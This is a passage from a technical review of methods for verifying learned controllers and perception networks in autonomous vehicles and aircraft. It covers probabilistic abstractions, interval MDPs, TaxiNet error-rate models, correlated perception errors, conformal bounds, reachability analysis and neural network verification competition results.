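| Fuel control, network 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Total out of 210 | 37 | 44 | 93 | 102 |

Mosaic did much better than Breach, but so did the variant without the model check. Most of the improvement on these problems therefore seems to come from restarting the hill climbing from many different signals. The probabilistic model added 9 successes in 210 trials and made results worse for two controllers. Only the difference for TD3 is too large to attribute easily to chance.

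The model appears more useful on the recovery specification for cruise control, where Mosaic succeeded in 69 of 150 trials and the variant in 48. However, these results are less reliable because, for three of the five controllers, Mosaic's average time and number of simulations exactly match those reported for the variant on the other specification. This looks like a copying error, and it affects two of Mosaic's 13 wins.

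The comparison also leaves out the simulations needed to build the model. Mosaic's successful searches typically took 50 to 100 simulations, but building the model had already taken 20,000. Based on the times reported for random search, a cruise control simulation takes about 1.3 to 5.3 seconds, depending on the controller, so collecting the data would take roughly 7 to 29 hours on one machine. The searches took a few minutes. The data can be reused for other specifications and for monitoring, which makes the time spent collecting it easier to justify.

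Those 20,000 runs may also already contain the failures. A cell can be unsafe only if some recorded run had low robustness there. If "low" means below zero, that run is a counterexample to the specification used for the labels, and searching for another adds little. The model is more helpful for finding violations of a different specification, such as the recovery rule.

### Switching to a conventional controller

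Mosaic can also use the model as a monitor. Every five seconds, it finds the cell the system is in and runs the same model-checking query for that cell. If the result is "unsafe", a conventional controller takes over; otherwise, the learned controller stays in control.

Xie and colleagues ran each system 100 times with random inputs. They measured safety as the share of time steps in which a safety condition held, and performance as the share in which the system met a stricter target, such as driving close to the set speed.

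| Controller | Safety, learned alone | Safety, with switching | Performance, learned alone | Performance, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, TD3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Cruise control, network 1 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Cruise control, network 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Fuel control, network 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Fuel control, network 2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
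| Chemical reactor, DDPG | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first cruise control network's safety score improved most, from 0.51 to 0.98. But the conventional controller alone scored 0.97 for safety and 0.65 for performance, almost the same as the combined system. The monitor probably left the conventional controller in control most of the time, in which case removing the network would give the same result. TD3 is better evidence for switching, because its safety improved without any loss of performance.

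Switching to the conventional fuel controller made fuel control less safe, because that controller scored only 0.72 for safety, below both networks. An engineer can catch this by testing the fallback before building a monitor around it. An average score isn't enough, since the fallback takes over when the system is already in trouble and may do worse there than in ordinary operation.

Checking only every five seconds is another weakness. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres between checks, and a danger that develops just after one check may cause a collision before the next. The checks could be more frequent, since each query took about 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

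### Whether the probabilities are right

Xie and colleagues tested the accuracy of their models with 1,000 new random traces for each. They looked up the cell for every state in these traces and checked whether the cell's label matched the state's own robustness. The labels matched 92.22 per cent of the time on average over the nine controllers. Cruise control averaged 86.04 per cent, which the team attributes to its larger number of state variables, and the other two systems were above 99.9 per cent.

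These figures don't measure whether the transition probabilities are right. Scrambling every probability in the model while keeping the labels would not change the score, but it would make the answers to the 10-step query worthless. A more useful test would collect the moments in new traces when the model gives, say, a 30 per cent chance of becoming unsafe within 10 steps, and check whether the system became unsafe within that time in about 30 per cent of cases.

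The score also combines two errors with different consequences: false alarms, when a safe state falls in an unsafe cell, and missed hazards, when an unsafe state falls in a safe cell. If a system is almost always safe, a model that labels every cell safe will score close to 100 per cent. Xie and colleagues don't report how many states were unsafe, so the 99.99 per cent for fuel control is hard to interpret.

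Estimates based on few samples are unreliable even when the labels are correct. If the runs never go straight from a cell to an unsafe one, the formula gives that move a probability of 0, whether they left the cell 1,000 times or only five, although five exits are much weaker evidence. Random runs rarely visit extreme situations, so the cells near a hazard often have the fewest counts.

The counts also depend on how the team chose the inputs. In Mosaic's model, the actions are the controller's commands, and the lead car's behaviour is part of the randomness. If the random signals rarely included hard braking by the lead car, the model will give it a low probability, whatever happens on real roads. During a search, hill climbing then deliberately moves away from the kind of signal that produced the counts. (Păsăreanu and colleagues' model of TaxiNet has different inputs, since it takes its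 probabilities from the perception network's measured error rates.)

#### What merging does to history

Merging states into cells can also destroy the Markov property. Suppose the cells record only the gap between two cars, in bands of 10 metres. Half of the recorded cars in the 20–30 metre band are closing in on the car ahead and half are dropping back, so the estimated probability of moving to the 10–20 metre band is 0.5. But a car that has just come from the 30–40 metre band is closing in, so its real probability of making that move is nearly 1. If the next band is similarly mixed, the model gives this car a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of moving inwards twice in a row, when the real probability is still close to 1.

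*Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a point that moves round a circle by a quarter turn plus a small random amount at each step. An observer sees only which region the point is in. The point sometimes moves from the second region to the first, but never immediately after moving from the first to the second, so the current region alone is not enough to predict the next one.

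*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that merging just two states of an MDP can have this effect. It also points out that one grouping of states is compatible with many MDPs, depending on the weight of each merged state. In Mosaic, the random runs set those weights, so the model can be accurate on average over those runs but badly wrong about the one run an engineer is worried about.

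Mosaic's refinement step doesn't solve this, because it splits cells by robustness. Two cars with the same gap and the same robustness can stay in one cell even if one is closing in fast and the other is falling behind.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

More recent methods deal with both thin sampling and merging by giving a range for each probability. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds such a model, called an interval MDP, from samples. The method needs a Lipschitz constant L for the system. If two states a distance d apart meet the same random disturbance, they are at most L × d apart one step later.

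For each cell and action, the tool samples M moves starting from inside the cell. It then draws a ball around the end point of each move, large enough to contain the end point from any other start in the same cell under the same disturbance. For a given target cell, it makes two counts:

- M_low is the number of balls that lie completely inside the target.
- M_high is the number of balls that touch the target at all.

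The tool calculates the limits of the interval as

lower = Beta⁻¹(β/2; M_low, M − M_low + 1)

upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − β/2; M_high + 1, M − M_high)

where Beta⁻¹ gives a quantile of the beta distribution and β is the accepted chance that this interval is wrong. In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 moves from "close" ended in the unsafe cell, so Mosaic's probability is 0.1. Suppose 12 of the balls lie completely inside the unsafe cell and 40 touch it. With β at 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.26.

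The intervals also widen when data are scarce. If no ball touches the unsafe cell in 1,000 samples, the upper limit is about 0.004, but with five samples it is 0.52. DARSY samples every combination of cell and action, so its coverage doesn't depend on where random runs go. This requires a simulator that can start from any state.

Each interval applies to every state in the cell. How the system reached the cell doesn't matter, because history can only affect where in the cell it is. The tool assumes the least favourable probabilities within the intervals at every step, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the system satisfies its specification. This bound holds with a confidence level that the user chooses.

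The guarantee is often pessimistic. Large cells or a large Lipschitz constant make the balls bigger and the intervals wider, and the tool must widen each interval further so that all of them are likely to be correct at once. Even a move that never appears in the samples gets an upper limit on its probability that is above zero, so in principle every cell could lead to every other. Badings and colleagues reduce this problem by using a first batch of samples to choose the plausible next cells and a second batch to calculate the intervals. They treat any move outside these cells as a violation.

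Unlike Mosaic, DARSY designs its own control policy and doesn't yet assess existing neural networks. An engineer could treat a trained controller as part of the simulated system, but the Lipschitz constant would then have to cover the network too. If the network's output changes sharply between similar inputs, that constant will be large and the guarantee may be too weak to use.

#### More dimensions

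Smaller cells require more sampling. DARSY's pendulum example has only two state variables, but dividing each into 200 intervals and allowing three actions gives 120,000 combinations to sample. Mosaic kept only three dimensions partly to limit the number of combinations.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of probabilities to estimate by treating the movement of each variable separately. With 10 intervals in each of three dimensions, a cell has 1,000 possible next cells but only 30 possible next intervals. In six dimensions, the numbers are 1,000,000 and 60. In tests on five systems, the largest a robot with four state variables, the method used up to 23 times less memory than a standard interval model. With the same data, it guaranteed probabilities of success up to 25 percentage points higher.

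The number of cells still grows as before, and only the table of moves gets smaller. The method also assumes that random disturbances affect each variable independently. A gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways and tilts it at the same time would violate that assumption.

#### Moves that nobody has seen

No amount of data can rule out an extremely rare move. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone can't in general certify that a system will reach its goal with probability 1. Certification becomes possible if we know a minimum probability for every move that can happen. For example, if that minimum is 0.01, the chance of missing a particular possible move in 1,000 samples is at most about 0.00004. Such a minimum is hard to know for a real vehicle.

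Unseen moves also affect the choice of algorithm. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that the standard methods carry over to interval models, but verification becomes more like a game against an opponent when a move's probability interval runs from zero to a positive upper limit. The analyst then doesn't know whether the move is rare or impossible, and over an unlimited time that difference can decide whether the system eventually fails.

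### Keeping some of the history

Another way to recover information lost in merging is to predict the next cell from earlier cells as well as the current one. Banse and colleagues compared two models of a system with two state variables, each with 531,441 transition probabilities. One had 729 cells and no memory (729² probabilities), while the other had 81 cells and used the last two cells visited to predict the next (81³ probabilities). The model with memory was more accurate, even though its cells were larger.

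This suggests that Mosaic might do better with fewer cells and some memory, but that would need testing. The system in the experiment was linear, and the theory assumes that the system settles into a stable long-run pattern, whereas an emergency stop lasts seconds. Banse and colleagues also calculate an upper bound on the model's error, but it is often uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error. An earlier paper, *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (2022), warns that a Markov chain built from data may have properties that the original system lacks.

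A monitor can use history without building a Markov model. *FMMDP* describes one that classifies sequences of recent states and actions. In most settings, it works best with the last 20 to 30 steps. In six simulated environments, it caught every failure, an average of 19 steps in advance, with a false positive rate of 2.4 per cent. Such a monitor can warn of failures like those it was trained on, but it doesn't give a probability that an engineer could use in a larger calculation.

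### Sampling the simulator directly

An engineer can also skip the model and estimate the probability from new simulations, a method called statistical model checking. To estimate the chance of becoming unsafe within 10 steps, the engineer runs the simulator many times from the current state and counts how many runs become unsafe within that limit. This method doesn't merge states, so it avoids most of the problems above.

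Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, compared learning a model with direct sampling on benchmark systems, two real systems and randomly generated models. They found that learning may be no more effective than sampling in the same amount of time. Learned models have an advantage for questions with no time limit, because every simulation has to end at some point. Learned models also suit live monitoring, where a vehicle may not have time to run hundreds of simulations before each decision.

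An engineer who does build a model can collect the data in rounds. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler and Muškardin (2023) also reduce the dimensions and group similar states, then use the model to control the system and add the new runs to the data. This improves the model in the regions the controller visits. On a simulated moon landing, control based on their model earned rewards similar to or higher than those of deep reinforcement learning. Mosaic collects all its traces at random before the analysis begins, so it does not refine its model in this way.

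*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses direct sampling during training. The method trains a neural controller in a small region of operating conditions, then gradually enlarges the region while testing the controller by statistical model checking. This produces a controller and a region in which the tests support its safety. Engineers can use the size of that region to compare controllers before deployment.

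## Replacing the camera and perception network with measured error rates

A model of TaxiNet's closed loop has to include the network's estimates, which depend on camera images that nobody can fully describe. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the images out of the model. They measure how often the network mistakes each true position or heading for another, and use these frequencies as probabilities in a Markov chain of the whole system. The chain's size depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network, so the method also works for networks far too large for a verifier. It needs only a set of labelled images and the network's estimates for them.

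### From 11,108 pictures to a Markov chain

The pictures came from Boeing. The team divided the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into three bands of about 23 degrees. They then counted the network's answers in a confusion matrix, a table of true values against estimates. The matrix for the heading is:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
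|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count in the confusion matrix by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network classifies the heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675 and as left with probability 0.304. It correctly classifies 95.7 per cent of left headings but only 51.6 per cent of right ones, possibly because of where the camera is mounted. A second matrix covers the aircraft's position.

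Each time step of the model then has four parts:

1. Draw an estimated position from the matrix row for the true position.
2. Draw an estimated heading in the same way.
3. Let the controller choose between turning left, turning right and going straight.
4. Move the aircraft to its new position and heading.

The run fails if the aircraft exceeds the 8-metre or 35-degree limit. PRISM, the model checker that Mosaic also uses, calculates the probability of failure within a given number of steps.

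### A failure in two steps

The shortest route to failure can be worked out by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The controller wrongly turns right if the network sees the aircraft in the centre but pointing left, or sees it on the left and pointing left or straight. The probability of this is

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.266

The aircraft is now to the right of the centreline and pointing right. A second right turn takes it past 35 degrees, and the probability of that is

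0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.037

Multiplying the two gives 0.0098, or about 1 per cent. Two wrong left turns would also cause a failure, but the probability is only about 5 in a million, because the network almost never confuses left with right when the aircraft is on the left and pointing left.

Nearly all of the 1 per cent comes from one combination of three mistakes. The network first reads a straight heading as left, which it does in 30 per cent of such pictures. At the next step it reads a position on the right as central (34 per cent) and a right heading as left (11 per cent). Confusing right with left is a serious mistake, but it isn't enough to cause the failure. If the network misread only the heading at the second step, the controller would go straight, and if it misread only the position, the controller would turn left, back towards the centre. An engineer looking for a single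 picture that causes the failure would therefore miss this combination.

The 1 per cent figure depends on the model's coarse heading bands. Headings of 12 and 34 degrees to the right fall in the same band, so any further right turn counts as a failure, although a real aircraft at 12 degrees might stay within the limit.

### Rejecting doubtful pictures

The team also tested a check that rejects pictures the network is likely to misread. The check applies rules learned from 5,554 other pictures to the values of neurons in the network's last layers. One rule matched 755 of those pictures, and the network's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees for every one. When a picture matches a rule, the system rejects it and takes another picture, aborting after ten rejections in a row.

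Of the 11,108 pictures, 82.1 per cent passed the check. Among these, the network misclassified a right heading as left in 4.8 per cent of cases, down from 10.7 per cent. The same two-step calculation now gives 0.237 × 0.018, or about 0.43 per cent, less than half the original risk. Unlike the rest of the method, the check needs access to the network's internals.

The measured rates are estimates, so the team used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of failure. FACT could not get beyond four steps within two hours, whereas PRISM handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second when calculating the probability without intervals. The intervals therefore cover only the first moments of a taxi run. Even for four steps, the team had to leave out mistakes that never appeared in the data, such as reading a left heading as right. The true rate of such a mistake could still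 be about 0.14 per cent even if it never occurred in 2,101 pictures. The team could include these mistakes in only one case, over three steps, and the interval hardly changed.

### Bright and dark pictures

Confidence intervals account for a small number of pictures, but not for a mix of pictures that differs from the one in operation. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested how much the mix matters by dividing Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright pictures and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. When the aircraft was central and straight in the dark pictures, TaxiNet classified it as pointing left, the error that starts the two-step failure, in 621 pictures and classified it correctly in 499.

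Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov chain for each kind of light and calculated the probability of failure over 40 steps, for an aircraft that almost always starts centred and straight:

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark halfway | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright halfway | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

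The last row corresponds to the original method, which puts all the pictures in one matrix. Its result, about 31 per cent, is close to the average risk over many runs. The accuracy figures imply that about 57 per cent of the pictures were dark, and if the light stayed the same throughout each run, the average risk would be about 33 per cent. But hardly any single run has a risk near 31 per cent. An airport that relied on this figure would overestimate its risk tenfold if it allowed automatic taxiing only in good light, and underestimate it by almost half if it allowed it only in poor light.

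The team also proved an upper bound on the probability of failure in changing light that doesn't require knowing the order of bright and dark periods. For k periods of 20 steps each, the bound is 1 − (1 − 0.306)^k, provided the aircraft starts in a suitable position. It reaches 84 per cent after five periods, so it is of little use for a system this unreliable. Watson and colleagues advise taking the high probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so simplified.

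### Errors that last

Even with separate matrices for bright and dark conditions, the model draws the error at each step independently. But pictures taken a moment apart show the same sun, shadows and worn paint, so if glare causes one wrong estimate, it will probably cause the next one too.

Suppose a network misreads 10 per cent of all pictures. In one case the errors are independent. In the other, glare causes all of them and lasts for 20 pictures on average, so a misread picture is followed by another with probability 0.95. The table gives the probability that a run of pictures, starting at a randomly chosen moment, is misread from beginning to end:

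| Pictures in a row | Independent errors | Lasting glare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 6.3% |

Both cases have the same confusion matrix. A vehicle that can recover from one bad estimate but not from ten would be safe in the first case and dangerous in the second.

The effect on TaxiNet's two-step failure is smaller but still large. If the errors are independent, the two heading mistakes occur together with probability 0.304 × 0.107 = 0.033. If they share a cause, this can rise to 0.107, the probability of the rarer mistake, and the chance of failure rises from about 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. The model also treats position and heading errors within each picture as independent. If one cause produced all three mistakes, the chance of failure could reach 9 per cent. Watson and colleagues avoid assuming independence within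 a picture by using one matrix for position and heading together.

Assuming independence over time may also make the check on doubtful pictures look better than it is. If each new picture has a 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused the first rejection, the next nine pictures will show the same sun and may be rejected too. In the worst case, the aircraft would abort at 17.9 per cent of its readings.

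This assumption matters most because collecting more separate pictures doesn't help. Engineers can correct an unrepresentative set by adding pictures from the missing conditions, but they need recordings of complete runs to measure how long errors last. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, encounters the same gap, because hazards come from sequences of errors but engineers measure the network one picture at a time. In its example, a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, gets the vehicle's speed wrong and turns left in front of it.

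Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of lasting errors in a driving simulator. They replaced the sensors of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a model that hid the vehicle ahead for random periods. They could vary how often the vehicle was visible and how long it stayed hidden. Making it visible more often reduced collisions only until it was visible about 75 per cent of the time. The length of the longest gap mattered much more. With short enough gaps, the car could avoid a collision even when it rarely saw the other vehicle.

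Short errors can be worse, though. In another test, the system kept losing track of a pedestrian crossing the road, so it treated each new sighting as a different person. It could not work out how fast the pedestrian was moving and did not brake. Engineers therefore need to know how a particular system responds to different patterns of error.

Using earlier estimates to correct the latest one doesn't remove the problem. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses all past actions and estimates to calculate a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state. This makes isolated errors less harmful, but the method still models each estimate as depending only on the current state. Suppose such a system used TaxiNet's rates and started with equal probabilities that the aircraft was pointing straight or left. Each "left" estimate is 0.957/0.304 = 3.1 times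 as likely when the aircraft is pointing left as when it is pointing straight. After five "left" estimates with no change in heading, the system would calculate odds of about 300 to 1 in favor of left. If glare caused all five, they would provide little more evidence than one.

### Ranges instead of single rates

A measured rate can also mislead because it is an average over a band. A detector might see an obstacle in half the pictures taken between 40 and 50 metres away, but far more often at 40 than at 50. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each rate with a confidence interval, fits a smooth curve to the detection rate, and widens the interval by the amount the curve changes within the band.

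They tested this on emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, using the YOLO11 detector to detect a stationary car. The approaching car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The range calculated from the widened intervals contained the true probability of safety for every band width they tried, while a model with plain measured rates never did.

The intervals came from 181,000 pictures taken during only 500 approaches, about 360 per approach. The formula treats every picture as independent, so it probably makes the intervals too narrow. In this test, the widening seems to have made up for that.

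Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use intervals for the measured error rates to judge whether old measurements still apply in a new environment. They collect new data and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. In a simulated task of steering to a waypoint, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests in the original environment. It was 0 in all ten tests with a constant error added to the waypoint's estimated position.

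That is a clear separation, but the team left out smaller shifts, the ones engineers are most likely to overlook, because it could not say whether they should count as a new environment. The figures are also medians over all the model's states, so the new rates could lie far outside the intervals in almost half of them. The safety guarantee was very sensitive to the grid. Halving the width of the squares raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent.

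Peper and colleagues' model also samples the environment anew at every step, so glare lasts for only one picture. Independence over time remains a common assumption. Nazeri and colleagues, writing in November 2026, also make it for random disturbances.

### Limits on the size of the error

A perception contract uses no probabilities, so it does not need to model how long errors last. For each true state, it gives a set of estimates that should contain the network's output, at least in some part of the environment. If the system is safe for every estimate in those sets, it is safe whether the errors are scattered or continuous. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that earlier work built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove properties such as a car staying in its lane.

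Suppose a contract for TaxiNet allows errors of up to 1 metre in position and 5 degrees in heading. Under the steering rule from the small version of the system, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, the aircraft stops turning when the two estimated terms cancel out. If both errors stay at their limits in the worst direction, it settles at

p = 1 + (0.44/0.74) × 5 = 3.97 metres

from the centreline, while pointing straight ahead. This is within the 8-metre limit but well outside Boeing's 1.5 metres. A model with independent errors that average zero would have the aircraft close to the centreline.

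The weak point is showing that the network satisfies the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* notes that engineers can check this only against data, because perception depends on the environment in complicated ways. If the network violates the contract in 1 per cent of images, the proof no longer holds, and Watson and colleagues point out that the contract gives no probability of failure to use instead. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also uses contracts at run time. The method works out which true states could have produced the current observations and acts on the riskiest. A car following another would then brake as if the gap were the shortest one consistent with its observations.

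Conformal prediction sets such limits from data with a stated confidence. Engineers measure n errors on labelled pictures, sort them by size and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest, and the next error has a probability of at least 95 per cent of being no larger. The errors can follow any distribution, but the new picture has to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive pictures from one taxi run don't meet this condition.

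One solution is to treat each complete run as a single measurement and use its largest error. An error limit calculated from these measurements then covers the whole of a new run, however long its errors last, as long as that run is exchangeable with the earlier ones. A limit with 95 per cent confidence requires at least 19 runs. The limit is often loose because the worst moment of a run sets it for every other moment.

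Limits that depend on the system's state can be tighter, since a network may be accurate in some positions and poor in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) tested this on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The computed set of states the car could reach was much smaller than with limits that depended on time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose the regions that get their own limits. Whenever the car might be in either of two regions, the calculation has to follow both possibilities. Turnquist merges some of these branches, which makes the result less precise but keeps the calculation manageable.

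## Proving that a closed loop stays safe

A limit on the perception error is useful only if the vehicle stays safe for every error within that limit. Reachability analysis can prove this, because it calculates with whole sets of states instead of single runs. An analyst starts from a set, such as every car between 20 and 21 metres from an obstacle, and repeats four steps:

1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set.
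2. Put the states and the range of outputs through the equations of motion, which gives a new set for the next moment.
3. Check whether the new set touches the unsafe states.
4. If it doesn't, start again from the new set.

Researchers call the new set an over-approximation because it must contain every state the modelled system can reach and usually contains others too. If it contains no unsafe states, every run of the model is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

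### One step of emergency braking

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, introduced a benchmark in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. One network estimates the distance d from a camera picture. Another turns this estimate and the car's true speed v into a braking command u between 0 and 1. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, give the equations for each step of 0.05 seconds:

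d ← d − 0.05v

v ← v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a verifier has shown that the command lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for every distance in the current set. The deceleration is then between 2.53 + 5.40 × 0.4 = 4.69 and 2.53 + 5.40 × 0.6 = 5.77 metres per second squared. Over one step the car loses between 0.23 and 0.29 metres per second, so its next speed lies between 9.71 and 9.77. The distance falls by half a metre regardless of the command.

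The analysis continues from those ranges for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. Even without braking, the modelled car decelerates at 2.53 metres per second squared, so 11.9 seconds is enough time to stop from 30 metres per second. The proof succeeds if the highest possible speed reaches zero while the lowest possible distance is still above zero.

### Where the slack comes from

Suppose the speed in the last example is no longer known exactly, but lies between 9.9 and 10.1, and the network's braking command rises linearly with speed from 0.4 to 0.6 across that range. Faster cars brake harder, so the range of possible speeds narrows. An analysis that keeps only the two ranges doesn't track which command goes with which speed, so it must allow for a slow car that brakes hard and a fast car that brakes gently, although neither can occur.

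| Calculation | Next speed (m/s) | Width of range |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9.67 to 9.81 | 0.146 |
| Two separate ranges | 9.61 to 9.87 | 0.254 |
| The same, with the speeds split in half | 9.64 to 9.84 | 0.200 |

The real range narrows from 0.2 to 0.146 metres per second, but the computed range widens to 0.254. The next step starts from the computed range, so the error compounds. If the command kept rising with speed at the same rate, the real range would be 0.04 metres per second wide after five steps, and the computed range would be 0.66.

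Splitting reduces the slack because each piece pairs a narrower range of speeds with a narrower range of commands. Here, splitting the speed range in half removes half of the slack. But splitting the range of every state variable in half multiplies the number of pieces by 4 with two variables and by 4,096 with twelve.

Symbolic analysis keeps the connection between speed and command, which is lost when each is treated as a separate range. The command in this example is v − 9.5, so the next speed is 0.73v + 2.44, which gives the exact range. Unrolling means substituting this formula into itself for several steps, so that the final speed is expressed in terms of the starting speed. A real network is not linear, so a verifier bounds its output above and below with linear functions. Each extra step adds another copy of the network to the calculation, which soon becomes too large.

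Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states could lead to them. We can do a rough version by hand. A car at 5 metres per second stops within about 5.1 metres even if the network never brakes, so a car at that speed or slower cannot collide if it is further away than that. Once every state in the forward set meets these conditions, the analyst can stop and skip the last few seconds, during which the set would have kept growing.

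*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how to combine forward and backward analysis. The analyst computes F steps forward from the starting states and B steps backward from the unsafe ones, and the system is safe if the two sets don't overlap. To prove that a system reaches a goal, the analyst needs a different backward set, an under-approximation containing only states that definitely reach the goal, and the forward set must lie completely inside it. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues provide algorithms for both kinds of backward set in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). They point out that researchers have paid much less attention to backward analysis, partly because the known techniques scaled badly.

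### How far verifiers get on networks alone

Bounding the network, the first step of the loop, is a research field of its own. Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input z to one unit lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between αz and 0.75z + 0.75 for any α between 0 and 1. A verifier propagates these linear bounds through the network layer by layer and adjusts each α to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

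If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into two cases by the sign of a ReLU unit's input z. The unit's output is exactly 0 when z is negative and exactly z when z is positive, so neither case needs an approximation for that unit. Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting on 20 units can produce about a million.

A yearly competition measures progress in neural network verification. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property the outputs should have and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

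| Benchmark | Numbers the input consists of | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| TaxiNet joined to an image generator | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Braking image generator joined to a distance estimator | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |

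When researchers first tried the collision avoidance problems, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a time limit of under two minutes per problem. The number of parameters matters less than one might expect, since the braking networks have between 500,000 and 68 million. Problems that take a whole image as input are harder, but the table exaggerates the difference because the people who proposed the two classifier benchmarks deliberately chose difficult cases.

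These proofs also depend on the verifier having no bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to support their positive answers with proofs that a separate program could check.

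### Loops that read the state directly

A controller that receives the true speed and distance has only a few inputs, so the main difficulty is usually the number of steps, not the network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that treats several steps of the loop as one large network. It encloses the equations of motion between linear upper and lower bounds, much as a verifier does with a ReLU. It can then split a unit of the controller or the vehicle's state at any step. In a test on two systems, splitting states in the middle of the run as well as at the start made the final set of possible states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces.

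The verification tool CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for closed loops with learned controllers. Sampling suggested that four of the specifications were false, so the tools could only compute the reachable set for those. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, and CORA, the next best tool, proved five. A cruise control problem with six state variables and 50 steps took CLIPPER half a second, while the other successful tools needed between 10 and 111 seconds. No tool proved the specifications for a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a docking spacecraft with only four.

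CORA was faster than CLIPPER on three problems in which the vehicle turns, probably because CORA uses shapes that can turn with the set, while CLIPPER stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If a square box turns by 45 degrees, the smallest box CLIPPER can draw around it is 1.41 times as wide. If the analysis keeps turning and reboxing the result in 45-degree steps for a full circle, the final box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the real square is back where it started. This growth is called wrapping error.

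These results all apply to models that update the vehicle's state in discrete time steps. Real vehicles move continuously, so the proofs do not directly cover what happens between steps.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

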